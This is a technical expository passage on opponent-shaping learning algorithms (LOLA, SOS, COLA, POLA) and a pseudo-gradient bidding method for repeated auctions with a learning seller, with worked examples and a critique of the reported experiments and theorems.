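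Foerster and colleagues also entered LOLA in a round-robin tournament, where each pairing played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. The other entrants were four established learning algorithms, including two forms of Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action. LOLA earned the most in the prisoner's dilemma and finished near the middle in matching pennies. LOLA's formula assumes that the opponent is a naive gradient learner, so its success against other kinds of learners in the prisoner's dilemma suggests that an approximate model of the opponent can be good enough.

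### Estimating the opponent from its moves

All of these LOLA players could read their opponent's strategy directly. For a more realistic test, Foerster and colleagues had each player estimate the strategy by finding the parameters that made the opponent's observed moves most probable, and update the estimate after new moves. They used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains one point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA players with direct access to the opponent's strategy took their own colour about 80% of the time, and those that had to estimate it did so about 60% of the time.

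These percentages are unreliable. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, report that the original game code had bugs, such as always breaking ties in favour of the red player, that make the results irreproducible. In their corrected version, LOLA players quickly learned to defect all the time, but the researchers also used a different network and form of LOLA, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

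The predicted step depends on the opponent's payoff U₂ as well as on y, which observed moves help to estimate. The players in these games know U₂, but a bidder in an auction would not, because it depends on the rival's private values. Suppose a rival's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. They could come from a rival with values up to 1 who bids half of each value, or from one with values up to 0.5 who bids the full value. In a first-price auction against someone who also bids evenly between 0 and 0.5, the first rival has no reason to change its bids, while the second is about to lower them, so the bids alone don't determine the correct forecast.

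### Two shapers on a tandem

The shaping term can also harm both players when both use it. Letcher and colleagues built a small example, the tandem game, in which two riders face opposite ways on one bicycle and push the pedals with forces x and y. Each wants to minimize a loss:

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y.

The shared term penalizes the riders when their forces do not cancel, and the other terms reward each rider for pedalling forwards. Because these are losses, each rider moves against the slope. With s = x + y, the slope of each rider's loss in their own variable is 2(s − 1), so naive learners stop at s = 1.

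Now let each rider predict the other's step with lookahead rate η. The predicted step is −2η(s − 1), and a change in the other's force changes one's own slope by 2 per unit, so the lookahead part is −4η(s − 1). This is also zero at s = 1, and LookAhead riders stop there too. For the shaping term, pushing one unit harder changes the other's predicted step by −2η, and each unit of the other's force adds 2s to one's own loss. The product is −4ηs, which is not zero at s = 1. Each rider expects that pushing harder will make the other ease off. The full slope is

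2(s − 1) − 4η(s − 1) − 4ηs = 2[(1 − 4η)s − (1 − 2η)],

so two LOLA riders come to rest at

s = (1 − 2η)/(1 − 4η).

For η = 0.1 this is 0.8/0.6 = 4/3. Both riders always change their forces by the same amount, so x − y stays constant, and each rider's final loss is s² − s − (x − y). Since s² − s is 0 at s = 1 and 4/9 at s = 4/3, each rider loses 4/9 more from any given start than if both had learned naively. Letcher and colleagues found the same in 300 simulated runs, where the average loss was 4/9 with LOLA and zero at the naive resting points. They state that LOLA's s exceeds 1 for every positive lookahead rate, but that holds only for rates below 1/4, and at 1/4 the riders keep pushing harder forever.

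The prediction works if the other rider is naive. The LOLA rider then keeps pushing harder while the naive rider keeps giving way, and s stays at about 1.125 when η = 0.1. The LOLA rider's loss falls without limit at the naive rider's expense. When both riders use LOLA, neither gives way as the other expects. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

### Turning the shaping down

Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) keeps each player's own slope and the lookahead part in full but multiplies the shaping term by a factor p between 0 and 1. At every step, it sets p to the smaller of two limits. The first applies when the shaping term points against LookAhead's direction, and it is low enough that the combined step still goes broadly in that direction. The second applies when the players' own slopes are small, and it equals the square of their overall size, so that shaping fades out near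 a resting point.

With η = 0.1, LOLA riders get stuck at s = 4/3 because the own slope (0.667), the lookahead part (−0.133) and the shaping term (−0.533) cancel. If two SOS riders start there, SOS halves the shaping term at the setting Letcher and colleagues used. The slope is then 0.267, so both riders ease off towards s = 1. In the simulations, SOS brought the average loss to zero.

Letcher and colleagues proved that, under a mild technical condition, both LookAhead and SOS converge to a stable fixed point of naive learning if they start close enough to it and the learning rates are small enough. They also proved that SOS can only converge to points where the gradient of each player's own objective is zero. This restriction did not lower SOS players' payoffs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where they mostly learned tit-for-tat and did as well as LOLA players. LookAhead players mostly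 defected. Tit-for-tat and constant defection are both equilibria of the repeated game, and shaping early in learning determines which one the players reach.

The first-price auction between linear shaders has only one equilibrium, so SOS cannot lead bidders to a better one. If two SOS bidders settle, they both bid half their values. A LOLA bidder earns its extra payoff by staying at a point where the slope of its own payoff is not zero, which SOS is designed to prevent.

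### When both players predict

A LOLA player assumes that its opponent is naive. This is false when the opponent also uses LOLA, and several researchers suspected that the false assumption caused the arrogance. One possible remedy is second-order LOLA, defined by Foerster and colleagues, in which a player assumes that its opponent uses ordinary LOLA. It did not help in the prisoner's dilemma. A second-order player facing an ordinary LOLA player earned −1.17 and its opponent −1.14, both worse than the −1.04 that two ordinary LOLA players earned.

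In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) studied what happens as the order keeps rising. In the tandem game with a lookahead rate of 1, the predictions keep growing. Starting from s = 1, a naive rider plans no change, a LOLA rider plans to push 4 units harder, a second-order rider 12 and a third-order rider 28. At a rate of 0.1, the sequence settles. They measured inconsistency by the gap between the steps players assume and the steps that would be right if those assumptions were true. By sixth order, inconsistency had fallen from 0.08 to 0.000002 at a rate of 0.1, but risen from 128 to 131,072 at a rate of 1.

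If the sequence does settle, and its slopes settle too, the limit is a *consistent* pair of update rules. Write f₁ and f₂ for the steps the two players take from any position (x, y). They are consistent if

f₁ = −η × the slope in x of L₁(x, y + f₂),

and the matching equation holds for f₂. Each player then predicts exactly what the other does. COLA, short for Consistent LOLA, looks for such a pair directly. It trains two neural networks, one per player, to output steps that satisfy both equations as closely as possible. This requires only second derivatives, whereas each higher order of LOLA requires higher ones, and it can work even when the sequence of orders diverges.

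Willi and colleagues proved that consistency does not eliminate the arrogance. With a rate of 1, the tandem game has a consistent pair of rules that moves riders away from every naive resting point. Whatever the rate, no consistent pair whose steps are linear in x and y can preserve more than one of these points. Their formula for the linear pairs has two solutions at η = 0.1, and the stable one rests at s = 1.17. Each rider's extra loss is then 0.20, less than half of what it is under LOLA.

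| Both riders use, with η = 0.1 | s = x + y at rest | Extra loss for each |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning, LookAhead or SOS | 1 | 0 |
| LOLA without the lookahead part | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| LOLA with both parts | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| Consistent rules | 1.17 | 0.20 |

(Willi and colleagues do not use the small-step approximation. Without it, LOLA rests at 1.31, so the comparison hardly changes.)

So at least one other assumption must be at fault. Letcher and colleagues had pointed out a likely one. A LOLA player chooses x as if the opponent's current step would respond to the new x, but the opponent cannot see the change until the next step. Consistent players make the same timing mistake, even though they are right about each other's rules.

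Consistency makes learning more stable. In a game with losses xy and −xy, naive learners spiral away from the equilibrium at zero. Willi and colleagues proved that LOLA and SOS also diverge at any lookahead rate above 1, while the linear consistent rules converge at every rate, and do so faster as it increases. They also tested an ultimatum game in which one player offered to split $10 either 5–5 or 8–2, and the other could reject an unfair offer, leaving both with nothing. COLA was the only method tested that reliably reached the fair split at a high lookahead rate. At low rates, every method reached the unfair split.

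Results in the prisoner's dilemma also depended on the rate. At 0.03, all the methods learned to defect. A player who assumes that its opponent will barely change its strategy has little reason to influence it. At 1, COLA learned a noisy version of tit-for-tat and earned close to the best possible total, although its networks satisfied the consistency equations much less well than in most of the other games. The experiments used the same number for the players' learning rate and their lookahead rate, so they do not show how a player fares if it overestimates how fast a slow opponent learns. In the first-price auction, that mistake can drive a bidder's payoff towards zero.

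### The same strategy in different parameters

LOLA's forecast also depends on how the opponent's strategy is parameterized. A linear shader could adjust its fraction α or the logarithm of α. Both allow the same bids, but at α = 0.5 a gradient step on the logarithm changes the bid only a quarter as much as a step on α does. A LOLA bidder that assumes η = 0.1 settles at 0.44 if it assumes its rival adjusts α. If it assumes the rival adjusts the logarithm, it settles at about 0.49 and gains almost nothing over the equilibrium. A bidder that sees only bids cannot tell which assumption is right.

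Zhao and colleagues found that this sensitivity can determine whether players cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA always found tit-for-tat when players adjusted their five probabilities separately, but never in 20 runs when the researchers mixed the parameters together, even though every strategy was still available. With strategies stored in neural networks, LOLA players cooperated only 41% of the time after both had cooperated in the previous round.

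Their method, proximal LOLA (POLA), measures change in behaviour rather than in parameters. The player looks for the new strategy that maximises its predicted payoff minus a penalty for how far its action probabilities move from the old ones, and it assumes the opponent's next strategy solves a similar problem. In its ideal form, the result doesn't depend on how the strategies are parameterised, provided each problem has a single solution. Practical versions only approximate this, but they raised the 41% to 99%. In the corrected Coin Game, POLA players came close to the maximum cooperative score, and did only slightly worse when they had to estimate the opponent's strategy from its moves.

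These gains required far more computation. Each POLA update in the Coin Game took 200 rounds of adjustment on simulated play, and a training run took about a day on one graphics processor. Zhao and colleagues warn that the reciprocity they count as success would be collusion between pricing algorithms. Bidders who learned to reward each other for low bids would raise the same concern, because the seller would earn less.

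### What replaced the one-step methods

Researchers still use LOLA and its refinements to study how learners reach one equilibrium instead of another. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) builds on them and describes Meta-MAPG (2021) as the extension from one predicted step to several. For larger problems, researchers have mostly turned to methods that don't need the opponent's gradient. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) presents M-FOS as a way around LOLA's short-sightedness and Shaper as a simpler successor. M-FOS learns from experience how its behaviour changes an opponent over the long run. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses Advantage Alignment, a 2025 method that also handles more than two players and continuous actions such as bids. Hu and colleagues, who tried LOLA and SOS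 in auctions, still predicted a learner's response but simulated more of it before each change of bid.

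## Simulating the seller's learning before each bid change

A one-step forecast misses most of what a slow learner will eventually do. Hu and colleagues therefore have the bidder simulate the seller's learning before it changes its bids. The bidder feeds the bids it is considering to a copy of the seller's learning program and checks which auction rules the copy arrives at. They call this the *pseudo-gradient* algorithm because the bidder estimates a slope from trial changes instead of deriving one. It has little in common with Neural Pseudogradient Ascent, which Heidekrüger (2024) studied as a way to compute equilibrium bids.

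### A seller and a bidder made of neural networks

The seller in this system uses *Myerson Net*, a design that Paul Duetting and colleagues published in 2019. A neural network converts each bid into a virtual value, and its structure guarantees that a higher bid gives a bidder a higher virtual value. The seller then picks the winner and the price as in Myerson's auction. Truthful bidding is therefore optimal in any single round, whatever the network's weights, and the seller treats bids as values. After each round, the seller adjusts the weights to raise revenue on the bids it has received. With two truthful bidders whose values were uniform on [0, 1], the network came close to the correct virtual value, 2v − 1, in 200 rounds.

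The bidder uses either linear shading or its own network, *Bid Net*. Bid Net computes a bid that rises with the bidder's value, then outputs the smaller of that bid and the value. This cap prevents overpaying. An ordinary minimum would give gradient methods a slope of zero wherever the cap applies, because small changes in the weights wouldn't change the bid. Bid Net keeps some slope there by using NeuralSort, a smooth approximation to sorting. The pseudo-gradient algorithm doesn't need this slope, since it only tries out changes and compares the payoffs, but the methods that Hu and colleagues compare it with do.

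### From future payoffs to the settled payoff

Suppose a bidder adopts a strategy x and keeps it. The seller's rules then move from θ₀ to θ₁, θ₂ and so on as it learns from the new bids. If λ is the discount factor, meaning the worth of a payoff next round relative to the same payoff now, the bidder's total payoff is

U(x, θ₀) + λU(x, θ₁) + λ²U(x, θ₂) + …

If the seller settles after T rounds on rules θ(x), all later terms contain the same payoff, and together they come to

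λᵀ/(1 − λ) · U(x, θ(x)).

The first T rounds make up 1 − λᵀ of the total weight, which approaches 0 as λ approaches 1. A patient enough bidder can therefore ignore those rounds and choose the x that maximizes U(x, θ(x)), its payoff once the seller's learning has settled.

How patient the bidder must be depends on how fast the seller learns. If the seller needs 200 rounds to settle, a bidder that discounts by 1% per round places 87% of its weight on those rounds, so the approximation fails badly. With a discount of 0.01% per round, that share is 2%.

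The derivation also assumes that the seller eventually settles and that the bidder never changes x again, although the algorithm changes x in every round. Hu and colleagues argue that periodically reducing the step size can always make the seller settle, but a learner whose steps shrink quickly enough will stop even if its rule is far from optimal. The full formula would also contain the rivals' settled strategies, but the algorithm holds those at their current values and simulates only the seller's updates.

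### The inner loop

The simulation starts from the bidder's current strategy, one trial change to it, the rivals' current strategies and the seller's current rules. It then runs as follows:

1. Make a copy of the seller's network that produces the same winners and prices as the original.
2. Draw a sample of bids, using the trial strategy for the bidder and the current strategies for its rivals.
3. Calculate how the copy's revenue on that sample would change with its weights.
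4. Move the copy's weights one step in the direction that raises revenue, with the lookahead rate as the step size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and return the copy's final rules.

In their earlier draft, Hu and colleagues give the settings as ten repetitions and a lookahead rate of 0.1.

A smaller example shows why simulating ten of the seller's steps is better than simulating one. Suppose a single bidder with values uniform on [0, 1] bids a fraction α of its value, and the seller adjusts only a reserve price r. The seller's revenue is r(1 − r/α), so each simulated step changes r by 0.1 × (1 − 2r/α), which moves the reserve toward α/2. At α = 0.8, the reserve stops changing at r = 0.4, and the bidder earns 0.175 per round. The table shows how the bidder's payoff would change if it moved α to 0.75 or 0.85, depending on how much of the seller's response it takes into account.

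| Trial fraction | Reserve stays at 0.4 | After one simulated step | After ten simulated steps | Once the seller settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −0.0039 | +0.0004 | +0.0118 | +0.0125 |
| 0.85 | +0.0025 | −0.0011 | −0.0115 | −0.0125 |

A naive learner would raise its bids. A bidder that simulates one step of the seller's learning finds almost no difference between the two, while one that simulates ten steps recovers nearly the whole effect.

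If a bidder starts out truthful, makes small changes, and lets the real seller settle after each one, it stops cutting its bids when α falls to 1 − φ, where φ is the share of the seller's adjustment that it foresees. With one simulated step, it stops at α = 0.72 and earns 0.194, compared with 0.125 for truthful bidding. With ten, it stops at about α = 0.11 and earns 0.347. The most it could earn is just under 0.375.

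The copy in the first step doesn't need the same weights as the seller's network. Hu and colleagues proved that applying one increasing function to all the virtual values leaves the winners and prices unchanged, as long as the function maps zero to zero. Many different networks therefore implement the same auction, and the bidder can use any of them as the copy, but they may learn at different speeds. If the copy in the small example stored the logarithm of the reserve instead of the reserve itself, ten steps at the same rate would cover about a third of the seller's adjustment instead of 95%. LOLA has the same sensitivity to parameters. Running the simulation until the copy settles would remove this sensitivity but would take more computation.

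### Choosing a direction

The inner loop evaluates one trial change. In each round, the bidder generates several random changes to its strategy, rejecting any that point in nearly the same direction as recent ones, and runs the inner loop on each. It then calculates

(payoff after the trial change and the simulated seller updates − current payoff) / size of the trial change.

This is the pseudo-gradient. The bidder takes a small step in the direction with the largest pseudo-gradient, if that value is positive. The other bidders and the real seller then update, and the next round begins.

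In the draft's experiments, the bidder tried four directions per round for 400 rounds. This required 40 simulated seller updates per round, or 16,000 per run, for each bidder using the method. Four directions are plenty for a linear shader, which can only raise or lower one number, but they cover much less of a Bid Net's search space. If a network had 100 weights, the best of four random directions would typically have about a tenth of the slope of the steepest direction, so progress would be slow but mostly in a useful direction.

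The formula can give the wrong answer when the real seller is still adjusting to the bidder's current strategy. It compares the payoff under the simulated future rules with the payoff under the present ones, so it counts gains from adjustments the seller was about to make anyway as effects of the trial change. Suppose the single bidder above has just moved to α = 0.8 while the reserve is still at 0.5, giving a current payoff of 0.117. After ten simulated steps, a trial cut to 0.75 raises this payoff by 0.067, or 1.3 per unit of change in α. A trial increase to 0.82 raises it by only 0.049, but that is 2.5 per unit, so the bidder would raise its bids when it should lower them. Trial changes of equal size avoid this particular error, because the cut to 0.75 then gains more than an increase to 0.85. A more complete remedy is to run the inner loop on the unchanged strategy as well and use the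 result as the baseline, which correctly shows the increase to 0.82 as a loss.

### When all bidders use the same algorithm

Hu and colleagues first tested the method with two linear shaders bidding for 1,000 rounds against a seller who used Myerson Net. Both bidders used the same algorithm in each test, and eight algorithms were compared. One was plain reinforcement learning, in which bidders follow the slope of their own payoff as naive learners do. LookAhead, LOLA and SOS add one-step forecasts. Consensus optimization, local symplectic surgery and competitive gradient descent are designed to reach equilibria without cycling. The eighth, the pseudo-gradient algorithm, was the only one that settled close to the linear equilibrium of 5/14, while most of the others drifted towards truthful bidding. It also earned the highest average payoff.

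The equilibrium-seeking methods fail because they look for equilibria of the three-player game in which the seller moves at the same time as the bidders. Truthful bidding combined with Myerson's rules is a Nash equilibrium of that game, since each side is doing its best given the other's current behaviour, so an algorithm that successfully finds equilibria finds truthful bidding. The better outcome for bidders is an equilibrium only of the induced game, in which they lead and the seller follows. SOS has the same limitation here as in the first-price auction.

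### Seven tests against other opponents

In a second set of experiments, one bidder used the algorithm under test and its rivals did not. In the first five settings, the rivals' strategies were fixed. The basic setting had one truthful rival and values uniform on [0, 1]. The other four each changed one feature: the rival bid (v + 1)/4, one bidder had values up to 2 instead of 1, one bidder's highest value grew from 1 to 2 during the run, or there was a second truthful rival. In the last two settings, the rival was a linear shader that learned with LOLA or SOS.

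The table gives the bidder's average payoff after 400 rounds. For plain reinforcement learning, LOLA and SOS, it shows the better of the linear shading and Bid Net results. The last column is calculated directly and shows the most any strategy could earn once the seller has adjusted. Bid Net's cap lowers these maximums by at most about 0.006.

| Setting | Plain RL | LOLA | SOS | Pseudo-gradient, linear | Pseudo-gradient, Bid Net | Limit |
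|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful rival | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Rival bids (v + 1)/4 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Bidder's values up to 2 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Bidder's values growing | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.52 at the end |
| Two truthful rivals | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| LOLA rival | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.31 | depends on rival |
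| SOS rival | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.32 | depends on rival |

The pseudo-gradient algorithm with Bid Net earned the most in every setting. In the four settings where only the bidder and the seller changed, it reached between 80% and 96% of the limit. Against a truthful rival it earned 0.20, a fifth below the limit, though Hu and colleagues describe its strategy there as close to optimal. The network that Nedelec, El Karoui and Perchet trained against a fully re-optimizing seller earned 0.246 in the same situation. Part of the gap may come from a very small reserve price in Hu and colleagues' simulations, which even the lowest bids had to clear. The shortfall is larger when the bidder's values grow during the run, because the seller is always learning from out-of-date bids and the bidder is predicting a seller that is still adjusting.

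Neither the published paper nor the draft reports repeated runs or error bars, but the noise can be judged from the plain reinforcement learner, which should end up bidding truthfully. The calculated payoffs from truthful bidding are 0.083, 0.073, 0.198 and 0.057 in the first three settings and the one with two truthful rivals, while the table lists 0.09, 0.09, 0.22 and 0.06 for this learner. The simulated payoffs are therefore too high by up to about 0.02. This error is as large as the gap between Bid Net and linear shading against a truthful rival, but much smaller than Bid Net's lead in most other settings.

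### Where the advantage comes from

When both methods use linear shading, the results are closer, with the pseudo-gradient algorithm earning more in five settings and LOLA in two. Against two truthful rivals, the pseudo-gradient bidder earned 0.04, less than it would have earned by bidding truthfully. It could have earned 0.10 by bidding about 0.35 of its value. Hu and colleagues do not explain this failure, but it suggests that simulating the seller's learning does not by itself guarantee a good result, even when the bidder has only one number to learn.

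Bid Net accounts for much of the difference, because it helped the pseudo-gradient algorithm and badly hurt the one-step methods. The published table hides this by showing only the better version of each competitor. In the draft, Hu and colleagues list both:

| Setting | LOLA, linear | LOLA, Bid Net | SOS, linear | SOS, Bid Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful rival | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
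| Rival bids (v + 1)/4 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Bidder's values up to 2 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Bidder's values growing | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Two truthful rivals | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| LOLA rival | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| SOS rival | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Against fixed rivals, LOLA and SOS with Bid Net earned far less than a truthful bidder would have. Hu and colleagues blame instability, which the network's many parameters make worse. This is plausible, since LOLA calculates its shaping term from the slopes of two networks at a single point and uses the result for the whole step. A pseudo-gradient bidder tries the change on a simulated seller and discards it if the payoff falls. But the two methods also differ in how many seller steps they predict, how much computation they use and whether they forecast the rival's moves, and the experiments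 do not separate the effects of these differences. A version of LOLA that looked ten steps ahead, or a pseudo-gradient bidder with an inner loop of one step, would have shown how much the longer simulation contributes.

The apparently strongest results, payoffs of 0.31 and 0.32 against learning rivals, depend a good deal on how those rivals bid. A LOLA or SOS rival also foresees some of the seller's response and shades its own bids, which lowers prices for everyone. Even a plain reinforcement learner earned 0.12 against them, up from 0.09 against a truthful rival. Against a linear shader at the equilibrium fraction of 5/14, no strategy can earn more than 0.281 once the seller has settled. Earning 0.31 or 0.32 would then require a rival that bids only about a quarter of its value. So either the rivals were shading their bids more than they would in equilibrium or the seller was still adjusting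 when the 400 rounds ended, and in both cases the payoffs might not have lasted.

### What the theorem guarantees

Hu and colleagues support the algorithm with a two-part theorem. The first part concerns a single pseudo-gradient bidder whose rivals never change their strategies. The bidder's strategy converges to the one with the highest payoff if the inner loop always returns the seller's optimal rules and the bidder tries an unlimited number of directions in each round. The theorem did not strictly apply to any of the experiments, because the inner loop stopped after ten steps and the bidder tried four directions. Hu and colleagues say the results still held, and with fixed rivals and Bid Net they mostly did.

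The second part is that if all bidders use the algorithm, the equilibrium of the induced game is the only stable point. Hu and colleagues also describe this as a proof that the system converges to the equilibrium, but having only one stable point does not guarantee convergence. Naive learners in matching pennies, for example, have exactly one resting point and circle around it forever. The draft's proof assumes that a bidder's strategy converges and shows that the seller's rules then converge too, which leaves open whether the strategy converges.

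For two linear shaders, one can work out the behavior near the equilibrium by hand. If both are close to 5/14, the seller keeps up with their changes, and their steps are small, then following the slopes of their payoffs brings them back to 5/14 without circling. This agrees with the simulation.

The theorem has a different problem when both bidders use Bid Nets. A Bid Net cannot bid above its value, so it cannot produce the unrestricted equilibrium strategy, (v + 1)/4. Capping that strategy at the value does not give an equilibrium either. If a rival bids the lower of v and (v + 1)/4, the seller rejects its bid a third of the time. A bidder under the same cap can exploit this by bidding so that the seller assigns it a virtual value of zero when its value is between 1/6 and 2/3. It then wins whenever the seller rejects the rival's bid, and earns 0.187 on average instead of 0.160. It is therefore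 an open question which strategies two Bid Nets would converge to. Hu and colleagues report no experiment that answers it, because both bidders were linear shaders whenever both used the pseudo-gradient algorithm. They also say that the algorithm reaches equilibrium with more than two bidders, but in their reported test with three bidders, two bid truthfully throughout.

### What the bidder has to know

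Hu and colleagues say in the draft's abstract that the algorithm uses "almost no private information about the opponent". That holds for the rivals' values. The inner loop needs samples of their bids but never their payoffs, so it avoids LOLA's difficulty in telling low values from heavy shading.

But the bidder needs a lot of other information. In the model, it observes everyone's bids and the parameters of the seller's network after every round. In the experiments where both bidders used the same algorithm, each also saw the other's shading fraction and payoff directly. To simulate the seller's learning, the bidder must know that the seller is maximizing revenue by gradient steps, roughly how large those steps are, and which bids the seller learns from. A seller that wanted to prevent this manipulation could keep its rules secret or change its learning rate without notice.

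Theoretical work on repeated auctions often grants bidders similar access. In *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026), which studies the problem from the side of an auctioneer facing no-regret bidders, the auctioneer reveals all bids and the auction format after each round. Advertisers see much less. According to Chen, Nabi and Siniscalchi, in *Advancing Ad Auction Realism*, they do not observe the identity or number of their competitors, both of which change from one auction to the next. They receive only partial, aggregated feedback, and the platform only partly specifies its payment rules. A bidder in that position could not build the copy that the inner loop starts from. It would have to infer the seller's rules from its own wins and payments, and any error would carry over into each simulated step.

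Later work has focused more on the missing information than on the simulation. In *A3M* (2026), the bidder keeps a statistical summary of its rivals' current behaviour, which a neural network updates after every round. If the bidder cannot see its rivals' bids, a second network estimates them from who won and at what price. The bidder then chooses its strategy to do well against the bids this summary predicts. This requires far less access than the pseudo-gradient algorithm, but the forecast does not depend on the bid under consideration, so a bidder relying on it can respond to changes in the market but cannot calculate what it would gain by causing them.

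## Treating rival bidders as slow to change

The pseudo-gradient algorithm simulates the seller's learning but not the other bidders'. Suppose a bidder tries a strategy x while its rivals use strategies y. With complete foresight, it would choose the x that maximizes

U(x, y(x), θ(x)),

where y(x) and θ(x) are the strategies and auction rules that the rivals and the seller would settle on if the bidder kept to x. The algorithm maximizes U(x, y, θ(x)) instead. Hu and colleagues assume that each rival's predicted change in response to x is about zero.

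Treating rivals as slow to change is a weaker assumption than it seems, because the bidder reads its rivals' current strategies again before every update. It therefore keeps up, one round late, with rivals that change for their own reasons, and misses only the changes it causes itself. In terms of the one-step methods, the algorithm keeps the shaping term for the seller and drops the one for the rivals.

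### Why the algorithm leaves the rivals out

Hu and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing among the several points where the other bidders might settle. This problem arises even with two linear shaders whose values are uniform on [0, 1]. Suppose one always bids 0.16 of its value. If its rival ignores the seller's response, the rival will gradually move up to truthful bidding, and the first bidder will earn 0.182 per round. If the rival allows for the seller's response, it will settle at about 0.23 of its value, and the first bidder will earn 0.230. The first bidder can't tell which will happen without knowing how its rival learns.

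Hu and colleagues also argue that predictions made without the rivals' private information would be badly biased. Suppose both bidders' bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. As in the first-price auction, a bidder can't tell from the bids whether its rival is shading, and here a shading rival could move either way. It is about to raise its bids if it ignores the seller's response, but it does best to cut its top bid to 0.25 if it allows for that response.

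A wrong forecast can be much worse than no forecast. If the bidder predicts that the rival will move to truthful bidding, but the rival cuts to 0.25 instead, the bidder will bid almost nothing, which is the best linear response to a truthful rival, and earn about 0.188. If it had assumed the rival would stay at 0.5, it would have bid 0.25 of its value and earned 0.240, very close to the 0.242 it could have earned with a perfect forecast.

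Hu and colleagues say that their experiments supported the assumption, but this evidence is weak. They report no tests of a version of the algorithm that predicts rivals' changes, and in five of their seven tests against other opponents, the rivals never changed strategy. When both bidders used the algorithm, they settled close to 5/14, as expected for bidders who treat each other as fixed. This result doesn't rule out that they could have earned more.

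### What a full forecast would add

For two linear shaders, one can calculate what the assumption costs. The earlier payoff formula applies when the first bidder shades at least as much as its rival. If it shades less, so that α₁ is above α₂, some of its bids beat anything the rival can offer, and its average payoff once the seller has settled is

3/8 − α₁/4 − α₂/(16α₁) − α₂²/(48α₁²) + α₂²/(24α₁).

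If the first bidder commits to a fraction below 5/14, the rival's best response is to shade less than it does. Setting the slope of the rival's payoff to zero gives the response α₂ as the solution of

12α₂³ = 3α₁α₂ + 2α₁²(1 − α₂).

At α₁ = 0.16, for example, α₂ is about 0.23. Trying different values of α₁ shows that 0.16 is about the best commitment. The table compares the calculated payoffs in this and other cases.

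| What the bidders foresee or do | α₁ | α₂ | First bidder earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither foresees anything, so both bid truthfully | 1 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Each foresees the seller and holds the other fixed | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| The first bidder also foresees its rival's full reply | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.230 | 0.269 |
| Both shade almost completely | near 0 | near 0 | near 0.292 | near 0.292 |

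Foreseeing the seller raises the payoff by 0.134, and foreseeing the rival as well adds only another 0.013. A bidder that foresaw only its rival's moves would gain nothing, because truthful bidding is optimal under fixed rules whatever the rival does. Hu and colleagues therefore chose the right agent to simulate in this game. Foreseeing the rival matters more in the first-price auction, where the seller has nothing to learn. The best commitment there earned 0.192 instead of 0.167, so holding the rival fixed gives up a gain of about 15%, compared with 6% in the game with a learning seller.

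The last row of the table would be the best outcome for both bidders, but either could earn more by bidding higher alone. If both bid 0.01 of their values, each earns 0.290. If one then switched to 0.053, it would earn 0.349 and the other would earn 0.206.

Even a bidder with a perfect forecast of its rival could miss most of the gain. Suppose it starts by bidding its true value and lowers its bids in small steps, letting the seller and the rival settle after each one. Its payoff rises until it bids about 0.43 of its value, then dips, and rises again only below 5/14 of its value. A bidder that stops when the next step looks unprofitable will stop at 0.43 and earn 0.222. To earn 0.230, it would have to search more widely.

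### How the error depends on the others' learning

In other markets, the harm from treating rivals as slow to change depends on how much they change and how much those changes matter. Vidal and Durfee (2018), in *Predicting the Expected Behavior of Agents that Learn About Agents*, modelled this for any group of learning agents. In their model, each agent has one correct action in each situation, and that action depends on what the others do. An agent's *error* is the probability that it takes a wrong action, and *volatility*, v, is the probability that the correct action changes from one round to the next. The *learning rate*, l, here means the probability that an agent corrects a wrong action in a given round.

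For an agent that never abandons a correct action and always changes a wrong one, though not always to the correct one, their equation simplifies. With A possible actions,

next error = v + (1 − l) · (1 − v(A + 1)/(A − 1)) · current error.

In Vidal and Durfee's example, l = 0.3, v = 0.2 and A = 20. An agent's error falls from 0.95 to 0.72, 0.59 and 0.52 over the first three rounds, but it never falls below about 0.44, the level at which the target's changes cancel out what the agent learns. With a volatility of 0.05 the error would settle at 0.15, and with 0.01 at 0.03. When volatility is low, the final error is close to v/l, the target's speed relative to the learner's.

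Volatility depends on the other agents. With a single rival that never abandons a correct action, it is the product of three numbers: the rival's error, the probability that the rival changes a wrong action, and its *impact*, the probability that such a change alters the first agent's correct action. An agent can safely treat its rival as fixed if any of the three is close to zero, because the rival has already learned what to do, changes slowly, or makes changes that rarely affect the agent's correct action.

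The slow-change assumption also leaves out how an agent's influence on its rival comes back to affect the agent. Vidal and Durfee found that an agent's final error depends more on its impact on the other agent than on the other's impact on it. If an agent's mistakes keep changing what its rival should do, the rival keeps changing its behaviour, and so what the agent is trying to learn keeps changing too.

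In a simulated test of the model, two sellers repeatedly chose one of 20 prices and a buyer took the cheaper offer. When both sellers learned slowly, the first seller's error fell from the start. When the second learned faster, the first seller's error rose before it fell. The equation reproduces this. The impact, calculated from the problem's description, was 0.17, and the first seller's learning rate was set to 0.005. If the second seller changes a wrong price with probability 0.005, the first seller's error falls from 0.5 to 0.498 in one round, but if that probability is 0.4, the error rises to 0.514.

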